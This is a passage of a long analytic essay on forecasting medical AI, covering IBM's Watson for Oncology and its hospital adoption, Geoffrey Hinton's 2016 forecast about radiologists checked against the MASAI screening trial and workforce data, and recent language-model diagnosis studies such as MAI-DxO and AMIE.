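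Finally, the software combined each candidate's scores into a probability that the candidate was correct. It had learned how much weight to give each score by training on about 25,000 old clues with known answers. It pressed the buzzer only if its best candidate's probability was high enough.

Accurate confidence estimates were a large advantage in this game. Suppose a system can answer 40 clues out of 100. If it attempts them all, it gets 40% right, but if it can identify the 50 it is most likely to get right and attempts only those, it can get 80% right. When Ferrucci and colleagues wrote, Watson was attempting 70% of clues and answering about 85% of those correctly. A contestant can stay silent on the other 30%. A medical system could also hand difficult cases back to the doctor, but doctors most want help with those cases.

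### From quiz clues to patient records

The design could be adapted beyond the game. Ferrucci and colleagues tried it on questions from TREC, a long-running competition for search and question-answering systems. It got about 35% right at first, and more than 60% after they added components built for that competition and retrained the scoring on its questions. This was a success, but the game and TREC both used mostly factual questions with known answers, which the researchers could use for retraining.

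Cancer treatment has no such answer key. Two good oncologists may choose different drugs for the same patient, and years later the hospital learns only how the patient did on the drug she received. The best treatment may also not be written down anywhere, especially for a patient whose first two treatments have failed, in which case a system that searches a library for a well-supported answer can't find it.

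Lynda Chin, who led the Watson project at MD Anderson, a large cancer hospital in Houston, said her team had trouble with the acronyms, shorthand and errors in patient records. "Teaching a machine to read a record is a lot harder than anyone thought," she told the medical news site STAT, whose September 2017 investigation appears in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. In *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (Strickland, 2019), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio made a similar point about the field as a whole, saying that AI systems of the time could not handle ambiguity in medical text and missed subtle clues that a doctor would notice.

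In principle, software could learn from what happened to earlier patients instead of from an answer key. Chin thought there was too little data for this, since even 10,000 lung cancer patients were not many. Suppose a hospital sorts them by four stages of disease, five genetic types, three age groups and four treatment histories. That makes 240 groups of about 42 patients. If doctors used three treatments in each group, only about 14 patients would have had each one, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Doctors also don't assign treatments at random, so a drug they give mostly to the sickest patients will look worse than it is.

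### What IBM promised

The day after Watson's quiz win, IBM ran an advertisement saying it was "exploring ways to apply Watson skills" to health care, finance, law and academia (quoted in Lohr, 2021, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*). Lohr reports that inside IBM, the scientist who had led the project was warning that the company had built Watson for a quiz show.

The table compares some of IBM's more specific claims with what followed. The first comes from Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson*, on a partnership with the speech-recognition company Nuance. The two from 2017 come from STAT's investigation, and the last comes from *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018).

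| Date | IBM's claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | A tool to improve diagnosis and treatment could be ready in 18 months | IBM began selling a cancer product around 2014, for treatment only |
| October 2013 | With MD Anderson, Watson would help doctors choose treatments for cancer patients | MD Anderson shelved the project in late 2016, before any clinical use |
| 2017 | Watson could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care | STAT found that it only passed on recommendations from doctors at one hospital |
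| September 2017 | Watson would cover 12 cancers, 80% of the world's cases, by the end of the year | It covered 13 by July 2018 |
| July 2018 | "We remain absolutely committed to Watson Health" | IBM agreed to sell its health data business in January 2022 |

IBM more or less kept its promise about the number of cancers Watson would cover. That promise was the easiest to keep, because the company could add a cancer by having more doctors enter their recommendations.

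### Watson for Oncology at Memorial Sloan Kettering

Watson for Oncology came from a deal that IBM signed in March 2012 with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Hospitals entered the details of patients who already had a cancer diagnosis, often by typing them in. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering patient details, then clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson". The software listed treatments, with its top recommendation in green, alternatives in orange and treatments it advised against in red.

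About two dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering chose the colours for Watson's treatment recommendations. STAT's reporters watched three of them work with five IBM engineers to teach the system about bladder cancer. The group had to decide what Watson should recommend when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder rarely cured such patients, and the radiation oncologist said that no randomised trial existed for many of these decisions. They still assigned colours because the software required a recommendation.

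Unlike the quiz system, which chose its answers from the evidence, Watson for Oncology based its answers on its training by doctors and then searched the literature for studies to show beside them. This explains a mismatch described by Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea. Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, but supported this with a study of patients whose cancer had reached them. Kang couldn't find out why, because the software did not show how it had chosen the drug.

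Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering defended their influence on Watson. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called it "a very unapologetic bias" based on vast experience, and said the hospital wanted to share its knowledge with doctors who rarely saw some cancers. That is a reasonable aim for a reference tool, but some customers misunderstood what they had bought. A doctor at Jupiter, for example, told patients they were getting "a worldwide consultation".

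Because Watson for Oncology received the diagnosis as part of its input, it was not the diagnostic milestone that many people took it for. *IBM's Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (Nosowitz, 2011) had described diagnosis as Watson's first job after the quiz, at a time when IBM had given a short demonstration. WBUR's *After 3 Years, IBM's Watson Disappoints In Cancer Care* (2017) still presented the product as a tool for "diagnosing and treating cancer". Its sales did not show progress towards Tetlock's diagnostician, "Watson MD", because they reflected a different skill.

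### The MD Anderson audit

MD Anderson was building a separate system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, which was meant to read patient records, offer advice on care and match patients with clinical trials. Work began in 2012 with leukaemia. The hospital and IBM announced the project in October 2013 as part of a programme to dramatically reduce deaths from eight types of cancer (The Texas Tribune, 2013).

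The University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson, published an audit of the project on 31 January 2017. The hospital had spent $62.1 million, much of it on outside consultants, and was not using the software with patients. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that the auditors found the project had skirted the university's purchasing rules. According to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*, the software could not use current patient data because nobody had updated it to work with the hospital's new patient record system.

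The auditors did not assess whether the software worked, though people often cite the audit as proof that Watson failed at medicine. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* makes this clear, and quotes IBM's claim that the pilot was "a success", which nobody can check from the audit. Poor purchasing and a change of record system could have ended a good project too, so the cancellation is only weak evidence about the software. Chin's account of the trouble with records and data is better evidence that the task was too hard for Watson.

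### Sales abroad and the concordance studies

Only two American hospitals had adopted Watson for Oncology by the time of STAT's 2017 investigation. IBM found more customers in India and Southeast Asia. It charged hospitals $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many products they bought. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients sat with five doctors while Watson's suggestions appeared on a large screen. The doctor in charge said this made it easier for junior doctors to challenge their seniors.

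Most research on the product measured concordance, the share of patients for whom Watson's advice matched the local doctors' choice. *Watson for Oncology and Breast Cancer Treatment Recommendations* (Somashekhar et al., 2018) compared Watson's advice with the decisions of a specialist panel at an Indian hospital on 638 breast cancers and found 93% agreement. *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology* (Lee et al., 2018) found about 49% agreement for 656 colon cancer patients at Gil Medical Center. Zhou and colleagues (2019) studied 362 patients in China with various cancers and found 96% agreement for ovarian cancer but only 12% for stomach cancer. A Danish hospital found about 33% agreement in an unpublished test and decided not to buy the system.

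The Indian agreement rate was calculated generously. Somashekhar and colleagues counted a match if the panel's choice was Watson's top recommendation or one of its alternatives. Without seeing Watson's advice, the panel also reconsidered the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson, because some treatments had become available since its original decisions. That was a good reason, but reviewing only the disagreements could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

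Much of the variation probably reflects where the doctors worked. At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand, oncologists followed Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, while Watson was trained on American practice. In South Korea, the national insurance system didn't cover the treatment that Watson recommended most often for breast cancer patients. A low rate of agreement in such places doesn't mean that either the doctors or Watson were wrong about the medicine.

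A high agreement rate doesn't mean Watson was right, either. Suppose each patient has one best treatment and local doctors choose it 80% of the time. A system that copied all their choices, including the mistakes, would agree with them 100% of the time, while a perfect system would agree only 80% of the time. A system that was also right 80% of the time, but made its mistakes on different patients, would agree with them only 60% of the time.

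Agreement is also weak evidence of benefit, because a patient whose doctor and software agree gets the same treatment she would have had anyway. STAT's reporters saw this at Jupiter, where Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen for a 73-year-old lung cancer patient that the oncologists had already chosen. The doctor found the accompanying articles helpful but learned nothing new from them. To measure benefit, researchers would have to give Watson's advice to some doctors and not others, preferably at random, and compare how their patients did.

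IBM had not run a randomised trial of Watson. Andrew Norden, who was IBM's deputy health chief until August 2017, asked whether anyone had ever done a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is poor because a skydiver without a parachute would almost certainly die, whereas a patient without Watson would usually still have an oncologist.

A better argument for valuing agreement is that Watson could help where specialists are scarce. Somashekhar told STAT that for every case his panel discussed, there were five it had no time for. If Watson reliably gave the panel's answer in seconds, those five patients might get better advice. The argument is stronger for a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists and followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Its patients may well have benefited, since they would otherwise have seen generalists with little cancer training. But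 the nearly 100% rate measures how much these doctors trusted Watson, and they were also the least able to notice a bad recommendation.

### The internal documents

In July 2018 STAT reported on slides that Norden had presented inside IBM in June and July 2017. According to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), the slides included customer complaints and criticism of how IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained the system. One or two doctors had trained it for each type of cancer, using a small number of invented cases instead of real ones.

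In the best-known example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that the recommendation was part of system testing and that no real patient had received it. IBM said that it had improved the software in response to feedback, with 11 releases in the past year, and that its cancer and genomics products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals.

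The slides are good evidence that the product made dangerous mistakes, because they came from an IBM executive with no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. The frequency of these mistakes is unclear from the slides, since "multiple examples" could be three in a hundred cases or three in ten thousand. IBM's figures for hospitals and patients aren't a rebuttal, because they measure how widely hospitals used the product.

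Memorial Sloan Kettering also had a reasonable explanation for the invented cases. Standards of care change quickly, so old patient records can teach software to recommend outdated treatments. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, had told STAT that the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer once changed within a week of a conference presentation. Invented cases avoid this problem, but software trained on them learns only from the opinions of the doctors who choose the treatments.

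Customers' public statements would not have revealed any of this. According to the slides, a Jupiter doctor told IBM that the hospital couldn't use Watson for most cases and complained, "We bought it for marketing and with hopes that you would achieve the vision." Within days of one of Norden's presentations, another Jupiter oncologist gave Gizmodo an interview that IBM had arranged, and he offered neither harsh criticism nor much praise.

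### The sale of 2022

By 2018, more than a dozen partners and clients had ended or reduced their cancer projects with Watson, according to MM+M, a trade magazine for medical marketing. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell its health data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm. The companies did not disclose the price, which press reports put at more than $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health data companies to build the division, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*.

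The sale was a bad result for IBM, but cancer software was a small part of the business that failed. At $200 to $1,000 per patient, the software would have brought in a total of $17 million to $84 million from 84,000 patients by mid-2018, not counting consulting fees. The whole health division took in nearly $1 billion a year before the sale but made no profit. Most of that money presumably came from the data companies, so the division's revenue and sale are weak evidence about whether Watson could treat cancer.

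### What hospital use could tell a forecaster

A hypothetical forecaster in 2012 wants to know whether, by 2017, software will be able to choose cancer treatments as well as specialists do, without copying choices that specialists have already made. She gives this a 20% chance. Her indicator is whether at least 50 hospitals will be using Watson for cancer patients by the end of 2017. She thinks this is 90% likely if the software has the ability and 20% likely if it doesn't, because she assumes that few hospitals would buy it in that case.

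The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. When the question resolves "yes", her odds rise from 0.25 to 1.125, and her probability from 20% to 53%. She now thinks software can probably do the job, although Watson for Oncology could only reproduce what one hospital's doctors had put into it.

She applied Bayes' rule correctly, but her 20% was far too low because hospitals had many reasons to buy a system that lacked the ability. IBM advertised it heavily, and regulators in the United States and South Korea did not require a clinical trial first. Jupiter wanted it for marketing. The doctor who ran the programme at Gil Medical Center told STAT that AI was going to be adopted throughout medicine anyway, so they might as well start early. A purchase based on expectations about future software provides little evidence about the current version.

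If she had put the chance of adoption without the ability at 60%, the ratio would have been 1.5, and the same "yes" would have raised her probability to only 27%. The table compares this question with two others she could have asked. All the probabilities are illustrative.

| Question | Chance of "yes" if the software has the ability | Chance if it does not | Forecast after "yes" | Forecast after "no" |
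|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do 50 hospitals use Watson for cancer patients? | 0.90 | 0.60 | 27% | 6% |
| Do outside oncologists rate its advice as highly as specialists' advice, without knowing which is which? | 0.70 | 0.15 | 54% | 8% |
| Does an independent trial find that patients live longer when doctors see its advice? | 0.30 | 0.02 | 79% | 15% |

A "yes" to the question about hospitals is nearly useless, although a "no" would have been strong evidence that the software didn't work. The trial would be the most convincing, but by her numbers it has less than an 8% chance of a positive result, partly because IBM had little reason to pay for one. The blind comparison is probably the best choice because it would be fairly cheap and would test the ability she cares about, provided that the cases come from hospitals not involved in the training. It would still measure expert opinion rather than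 survival.

A hospital's announcement of a project is weaker evidence than its use of the software, because hospitals announce projects before they know whether the software works. An announcement is about as likely if the software fails as if it works, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A question about whether a leading American cancer hospital would announce a project with Watson would have resolved "yes" by October 2013, three years before MD Anderson gave up on its project.

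Adoption might still matter if it helps a system improve, as it could for one that learns from how patients fare. But Watson for Oncology learned which treatments its trainers preferred, so another thousand patients in Thailand or India would not by themselves have improved its advice. This weakens an argument MIT Technology Review made after MD Anderson withdrew, that the shortage of medical data could hurt IBM's rivals more than IBM because large hospitals trusted the company and could provide the data Watson needed.

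The same reasoning applies to Watson's collapse. Taking the 2022 sale as evidence that machines would not diagnose well any time soon would have been the forecaster's mistake in reverse. The cancer product never attempted diagnosis, and IBM could easily have lost money on its health data companies even if another kind of software was about to learn to diagnose patients.

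## Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In late 2016, while hospitals were still signing up for Watson, Geoffrey Hinton made a forecast about deep learning, a different kind of software in which a large network learns to recognise things from examples. Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now." The podcast Data Skeptic identifies the conference as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would get much more experience.

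He then hedged, in the wording given by the teaching website MRI Questions: "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already." People who quote him often leave out the ten years. Wachter's *Premature Autopsy*, for example, replaces them with an ellipsis. But *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) reports Hinton giving both figures again, five years and ten, so the hedge was not a slip. The forecast therefore had two deadlines, late 2021 and late 2026.

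The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected, including Yoshua Bengio, who later criticised the medical AI of Watson's day. Gans separates Hinton's prediction about what software would be able to do from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice follows only if a hospital with better software needs far fewer radiologists. Hinton didn't state this assumption, but many people heard a forecast about jobs. The Economist's *AI, radiology and the future of work* cited him as an example of researchers who thought human beings could be "dispensed with entirely".

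Hinton revised the forecast in a 2025 email quoted in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025). He said he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected that in a few years "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" would interpret most medical images, making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". This is a different forecast because it keeps radiologists involved in interpreting images. It is also harder to score because "a few years" does not set a specific deadline.

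### Does software read scans better than radiologists?

For one disease and one set of test images, Hinton was right within about a year. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* opens with CheXNet, a 2017 system trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Hinton's reasoning about experience also holds up here, since a radiologist who reads 50 chest X-rays every working day needs about eight years to see 100,000. The software's advantage shrinks for rare conditions, because 100,000 X-rays would include only about two cases of a disease that appears in one X-ray in 50,000.

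Success on test images often doesn't carry over to another hospital, where the scanners and patients differ. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points, according to a passage from Mousa's essay quoted by Dark Daily, a news service for medical laboratories. That is a worst case, not a measure of the typical loss. If a system that caught 90% of cases at one hospital caught only 70% at another, it would miss three times as many.

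The strongest evidence from real patients comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, with the software marking suspicious areas for them.

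*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the work involved. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

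| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With the software, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, and the rate of false alarms barely changed. The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to count anything up to 20% higher as no worse, so the new procedure met that standard, but the trial doesn't show that it prevents interval cancers.

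These results also call for some caution, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. Even if the software had prevented no interval cancers, the share found at screening would have risen to 78.4% (338 out of 431), which is most of the improvement. But many of the extra cancers were small and invasive, the kind that screening is supposed to catch early. The next rounds of screening should show how many of them mattered.

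MASAI compared two radiologists with one radiologist plus a program. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial cannot show whether the software is better than a radiologist. In a statement reprinted by AJMC, a medical journal's news site, the lead author, Jessie Gommers, said that the trial does not support replacing staff but could justify using AI to ease their workload. The reduction in workload would be much smaller in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

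*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study, is a better test of the software by itself. It ran the version used in the Swedish trial and a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1% for the older one. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found. Given one woman with cancer and one without, the newer version ranked the woman with cancer higher about 93% of the time. Three other systems tested on Norwegian data had done almost exactly as well, and the paper suggests that AI working alone may have reached a plateau.

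Flagging nearly half of the cancers that radiologists missed is impressive, especially since some of those cancers had probably not yet grown when the women were screened. But most women who get a top score are healthy, so the score falls far short of a diagnosis.

Outside breast screening, the evidence is more anecdotal. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, published in August 2026, the Spanish radiologist Álvaro Palazón rates AI about level with an ordinary radiologist on emergency images of the chest and bones, but below a specialist in those images. Taken literally, then, the capability claim failed in 2021. Ten years after the forecast, it holds for some findings but not for radiologists' work in general, because they have to notice whatever a scan shows.

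### What happened to the jobs

The jobs claim is easier to score. In the table of US figures below, those for radiologists and training places come from Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*, and those for pay come from Mousa. The earlier numbers, except the rate per 100,000 people, are calculated backwards from the reported percentage increases.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
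|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | About 34,200 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) |
| Training places in radiology | About 1,090 (2010) | 1,449 (2025) |
| Average pay | About $350,000 (2015) | $520,000 (2025) |

The count of radiologists stops in 2022, but an economist quoted by Fortune in May 2026 said their number had grown by about 10% over the previous ten years. Fortune also gives a higher figure for average pay in 2025, $571,000. According to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026), hospitals offered 1,241 places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, 31 more than the year before, and filled 97.6% of them. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa's essay as originally published in Works in Progress, reports that vacancy rates were at all-time highs in 2025. The Mayo Clinic, which Lohr visited, had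 expanded its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400, but a single rich hospital is weak evidence about the whole country.

Meanwhile, the supply of software grew quickly. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* counts 1,357 medical devices using AI that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised, 1,041 of them (77%) for radiology. Like Watson's list of hospitals, this count doesn't measure benefit, because a device can be authorised without being used. According to Mousa, only 48% of radiologists use AI at all.

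The number of radiologists is weaker evidence against Hinton than it looks. The supply of new radiologists depends on training places, many of them government-funded. RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* lists stagnant funding for these places among the causes of the shortage. Anyone who began training in 2016 would have finished and looked for work whether or not the software was any good. So the total would probably have risen for some years even if hospitals had wanted fewer radiologists.

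Pay and waiting times are better evidence of demand. Radiologists' pay has risen 48% since 2015, but consumer prices rose by about 35% over the decade, so the real gain was about 10%, which is modest but hardly what one would expect in a dying occupation. HealthDay's *Getting a Scan?* (2026) describes a study of 2.6 million scans of Medicare patients, in which the wait for results more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, and quadrupled for CT scans. Most of the overall increase came in 2022 and 2023, just after Hinton's first deadline.

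Hinton's premise that there were already plenty of radiologists was therefore wrong too, and following his advice would have made the shortage worse. American doctors train for about five years after medical school to become radiologists. If hospitals had taken no new trainees from 2017, about 1,100 fewer radiologists would have qualified each year from 2022. By late 2026 the country would have lacked another 5,500 radiologists, or about one in seven.

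### Why the software did not replace the radiologists

Automating a task eliminates an occupation only if the task is nearly all of the work or others can easily take over the rest. Even reading images involves many tasks. Charles Kahn, a radiologist who edits a journal on AI in the field, told Lohr that for the most part the tools "look for one thing". A program that finds lung nodules perfectly saves little time on a chest scan if the radiologist still has to check the heart, ribs and liver. At Mayo, a program that measures kidney volume saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per scan, but she still interprets the scan.

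This seems to be the best-supported explanation for the years up to about 2025, because it follows from what most of the products do. It may not hold for later years, since Dark Daily mentions companies whose tools can identify dozens of diseases.

Radiologists also do much besides reading images, as David Autor, whose 2003 paper had predicted that computers would help doctors with diagnosis and not replace them, told Lohr. According to Mousa, reading takes up only 36% of radiologists' time, and the rest goes to other work, including talking to patients and colleagues, teaching and administration. These other tasks would keep the occupation from disappearing but not from shrinking. If software took over all of the reading and nothing else changed, 64 radiologists could do the work of 100. Yet hospitals are trying to hire radiologists, so the other tasks can't be the whole explanation.

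Radiologists' other work is not mostly surgery, contrary to a commenter's claim in the forum discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*. Interventional radiologists perform procedures guided by scans, such as blocking a blood vessel, which would be much harder to automate. But half of American radiologists did no work of this kind in 2023, up from a third in 2008, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). This shift has made the specialty more exposed to image-reading software, yet the specialty has not shrunk.

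Liability and payment rules are a popular explanation, but the evidence for them is thinner. A hospital that let software read scans alone would risk liability for missed tumours and could lose the fee, since American insurers generally pay for a doctor's interpretation. Ángel Morales, who coordinates the AI commission of Spain's radiology society, told Xataka that European law forbids replacing the radiologist because it classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires effective supervision. But the EU adopted that law only in 2024, so it can't explain the first eight years after Hinton's forecast. Nor do such rules explain why radiologists who are free to use the software have not become much faster. The rules probably matter most for tasks the software can do alone, and until recently there were almost none.

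The last explanation is that people are having more scans. If AI let each radiologist read 20% more scans while the number of scans rose by 30%, hospitals would need 8% more radiologists (1.3 / 1.2). But it is disputed whether scanning has grown. The Harvard economist David Cutler argued in 2026 that lower use of imaging had helped prevent a shortage, according to Radiology Business' *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists*. He cited a study showing that use had levelled off or fallen between 2010 and 2016.

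In the Neiman Health Policy Institute's *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (2026), Vijay Rao, who co-wrote that study, replies that it does not show what demand is today. The institute points to large increases in CT and MRI scans among Medicare patients since 2016 and to record workloads. It specialises in radiology policy and also produced the study of waiting times, so it is not neutral. Even so, it has better evidence than Cutler for the years after Hinton's forecast, because Cutler's data end in the year he made it.

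Some of the extra demand comes from AI itself. José Luis del Cura, a former president of the Spanish society, told Xataka that diagnostic tools had often increased the demand for radiologists' reports. Palazón said the software tends to mistake a nipple on a chest X-ray for a possible tumour, which somebody then has to rule out. These are two doctors' impressions, but they fit a May 2026 report by Issue Number One (2026), a journalism project at the City University of New York, on how complicated the promised productivity gains have proved.

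### Was Hinton only early?

Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist interviewed by Issue Number One, compares his field to the early days of self-driving cars, which needed more people than ordinary cars did. He thinks AI in healthcare is closer to where self-driving cars were in 2010 than to where they are in 2026. On this view, radiology still needs the equivalent of a safety driver, and Hinton made a mistake like the car companies', which got the dates wrong but eventually had a working product. Waymo's expansion after years of slow progress is a reason to take the comparison seriously.

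Software also appears to be doing some work that used to need a radiologist. The Swedish procedure gives most women one reader instead of two, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. According to Palazón, emergency doctors in Spain who have no radiologist available use AI to help them read images, and they read them better as a result.

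The rival forecasts have not done especially well either. In Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017* (2017), the radiologist Curtis Langlotz predicted that radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't. This does not seem to be happening, as about half of radiologists don't use AI and hospitals are short of staff. One difficulty with Hinton's newer forecast of a partnership is that people are not always good at supervising software. Knowable Magazine cites a study in which even experienced radiologists became much less accurate at reading mammograms when the AI gave them a wrong answer.

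The original forecast probably has its best chance of coming true in breast screening. A screening service could have nobody read the mammograms that the software scores from 1 to 9. In MASAI, that would have left roughly 8,200 examinations for two radiologists to read, cutting the number of readings by about 85% instead of 44%. If the newer software's Norwegian results held in Sweden, the service would still find about 6.0 cancers per 1,000 women, fewer than the 6.4 in the AI group but more than the 5.0 that two radiologists found without AI. This rough calculation combines two countries and two versions of the software, and a trial could easily contradict it, but it suggests that accuracy may no longer be the main obstacle. In a group the size of MASAI's AI group, about 22 women whose cancers a radiologist would have caught would get a false all-clear, and the service would have to tell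 them that no one had looked at their scans.

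## Diagnosis by language models

Whether machines can diagnose patients yet depends on how much of a doctor's work counts as diagnosis. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, correctly name the disease in difficult written cases far more often than doctors who have attempted the same cases. But nobody has shown that a model can take a new patient from first complaint to treatment without a doctor. There are several steps between these two achievements, so anyone forecasting machine diagnosis has to specify which achievement they mean.

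| Rung | What the software has to do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Pick the right answer from a list | Reached |
| Written case puzzles | Name the disease in a published case | Reached, against generalists who could not look anything up |
| Simulated consultations | Question an actor who plays a patient | Reached, mainly in Google's own studies |
| Help to doctors with real patients | Improve what the doctor decides | Reached for errors, but not yet for patients' health |
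| Care without a doctor's approval | Decide before any doctor has checked | Reached only for a few narrow tasks |

Software doesn't have to climb these rungs in order. An eye-screening program reached the top rung in 2018, years before ChatGPT, because its task was narrow. In general medicine, language models have reached the fourth rung at most, and the best evidence for that comes from clinics in Nairobi.

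### Exam questions and written cases

At the end of 2022, Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.6% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, where the pass mark is about 60%. Its successor scored 86.5% a few months later. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 scores on such tests were too close to the maximum to be informative. Exam questions also leave out much of a doctor's work, because they supply the patient's history and the relevant test results and include the right answer among the options. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that even medical students' exam results don't reliably predict their clinical skill.

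Nori and colleagues at Microsoft took away some of this help. They turned 304 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which doctors discuss a puzzling patient, into a game. The player starts with two or three sentences, for example about a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil. The player can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file answers only what the player asks. If the player orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, this model invents a plausible result, since "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Another model marks the final diagnosis.

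Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model act as a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests and one checks the panel's work. Using OpenAI's o3 model, it got 79.9% of the cases right at an average cost of about $2,400 in visits and tests, or 85.5% at about $7,200. The 21 doctors who took part averaged 19.9% at $2,963, and the best got 41%.

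That comparison puts the doctors at a disadvantage. They could not use search engines, chatbots or other online medical sources, because the answers were online. Seventeen of them worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. They spent about 12 minutes on each case. This is the nearest anyone has come to the contest on Tetlock's slide, but the opponents were not the best human diagnosticians and did not have their usual tools. The five-doctor panel also deserves only limited credit, because o3 scored 78.6% for $7,850 with just a short prompt, and the panel mostly made the diagnoses cheaper.

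A more serious limitation is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint. If 1,000 people saw a doctor about tiredness and ten of them had a serious disease, a system that flagged nine of the ten, but also one in ten of the others, would send 99 people for unnecessary tests. Only 8% of the people it flagged would have a serious disease. MAI-DxO may be much better, but Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure its false alarms.

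### Consultations with actors

At the next level, the software has to take the patient's history itself. Google's system for this, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), began as a text chatbot. The version that Nagda and colleagues describe talks to patients over a video call. Careful reasoning takes longer than a patient will wait in silence, so they split the work into three parts. The Talker replies after 2.6 seconds on average and looks at only the last five seconds of video. The slower Planner updates the list of possible diagnoses and decides what AMIE still needs to ask. The Perception Agent watches longer stretches of video and records signs such as a cough early in the call.

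In the study, 15 professional actors played patients in 100 scenarios, each once with AMIE on video, once with a text version and once with one of ten American primary care doctors on video. AMIE's top diagnosis was correct in 91% of the scenarios, compared with 77% for the doctors. The correct diagnosis was among AMIE's top three in 98% of the scenarios and among the doctors' top three in 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. Other doctors scored the consultations against a checklist for each scenario and gave AMIE 83% of the points and the doctors 68%. The widest gap was in observing and examining the patient (74% against 47%), because the doctors often just talked, while AMIE asked patients to move a joint or press on their abdomen.

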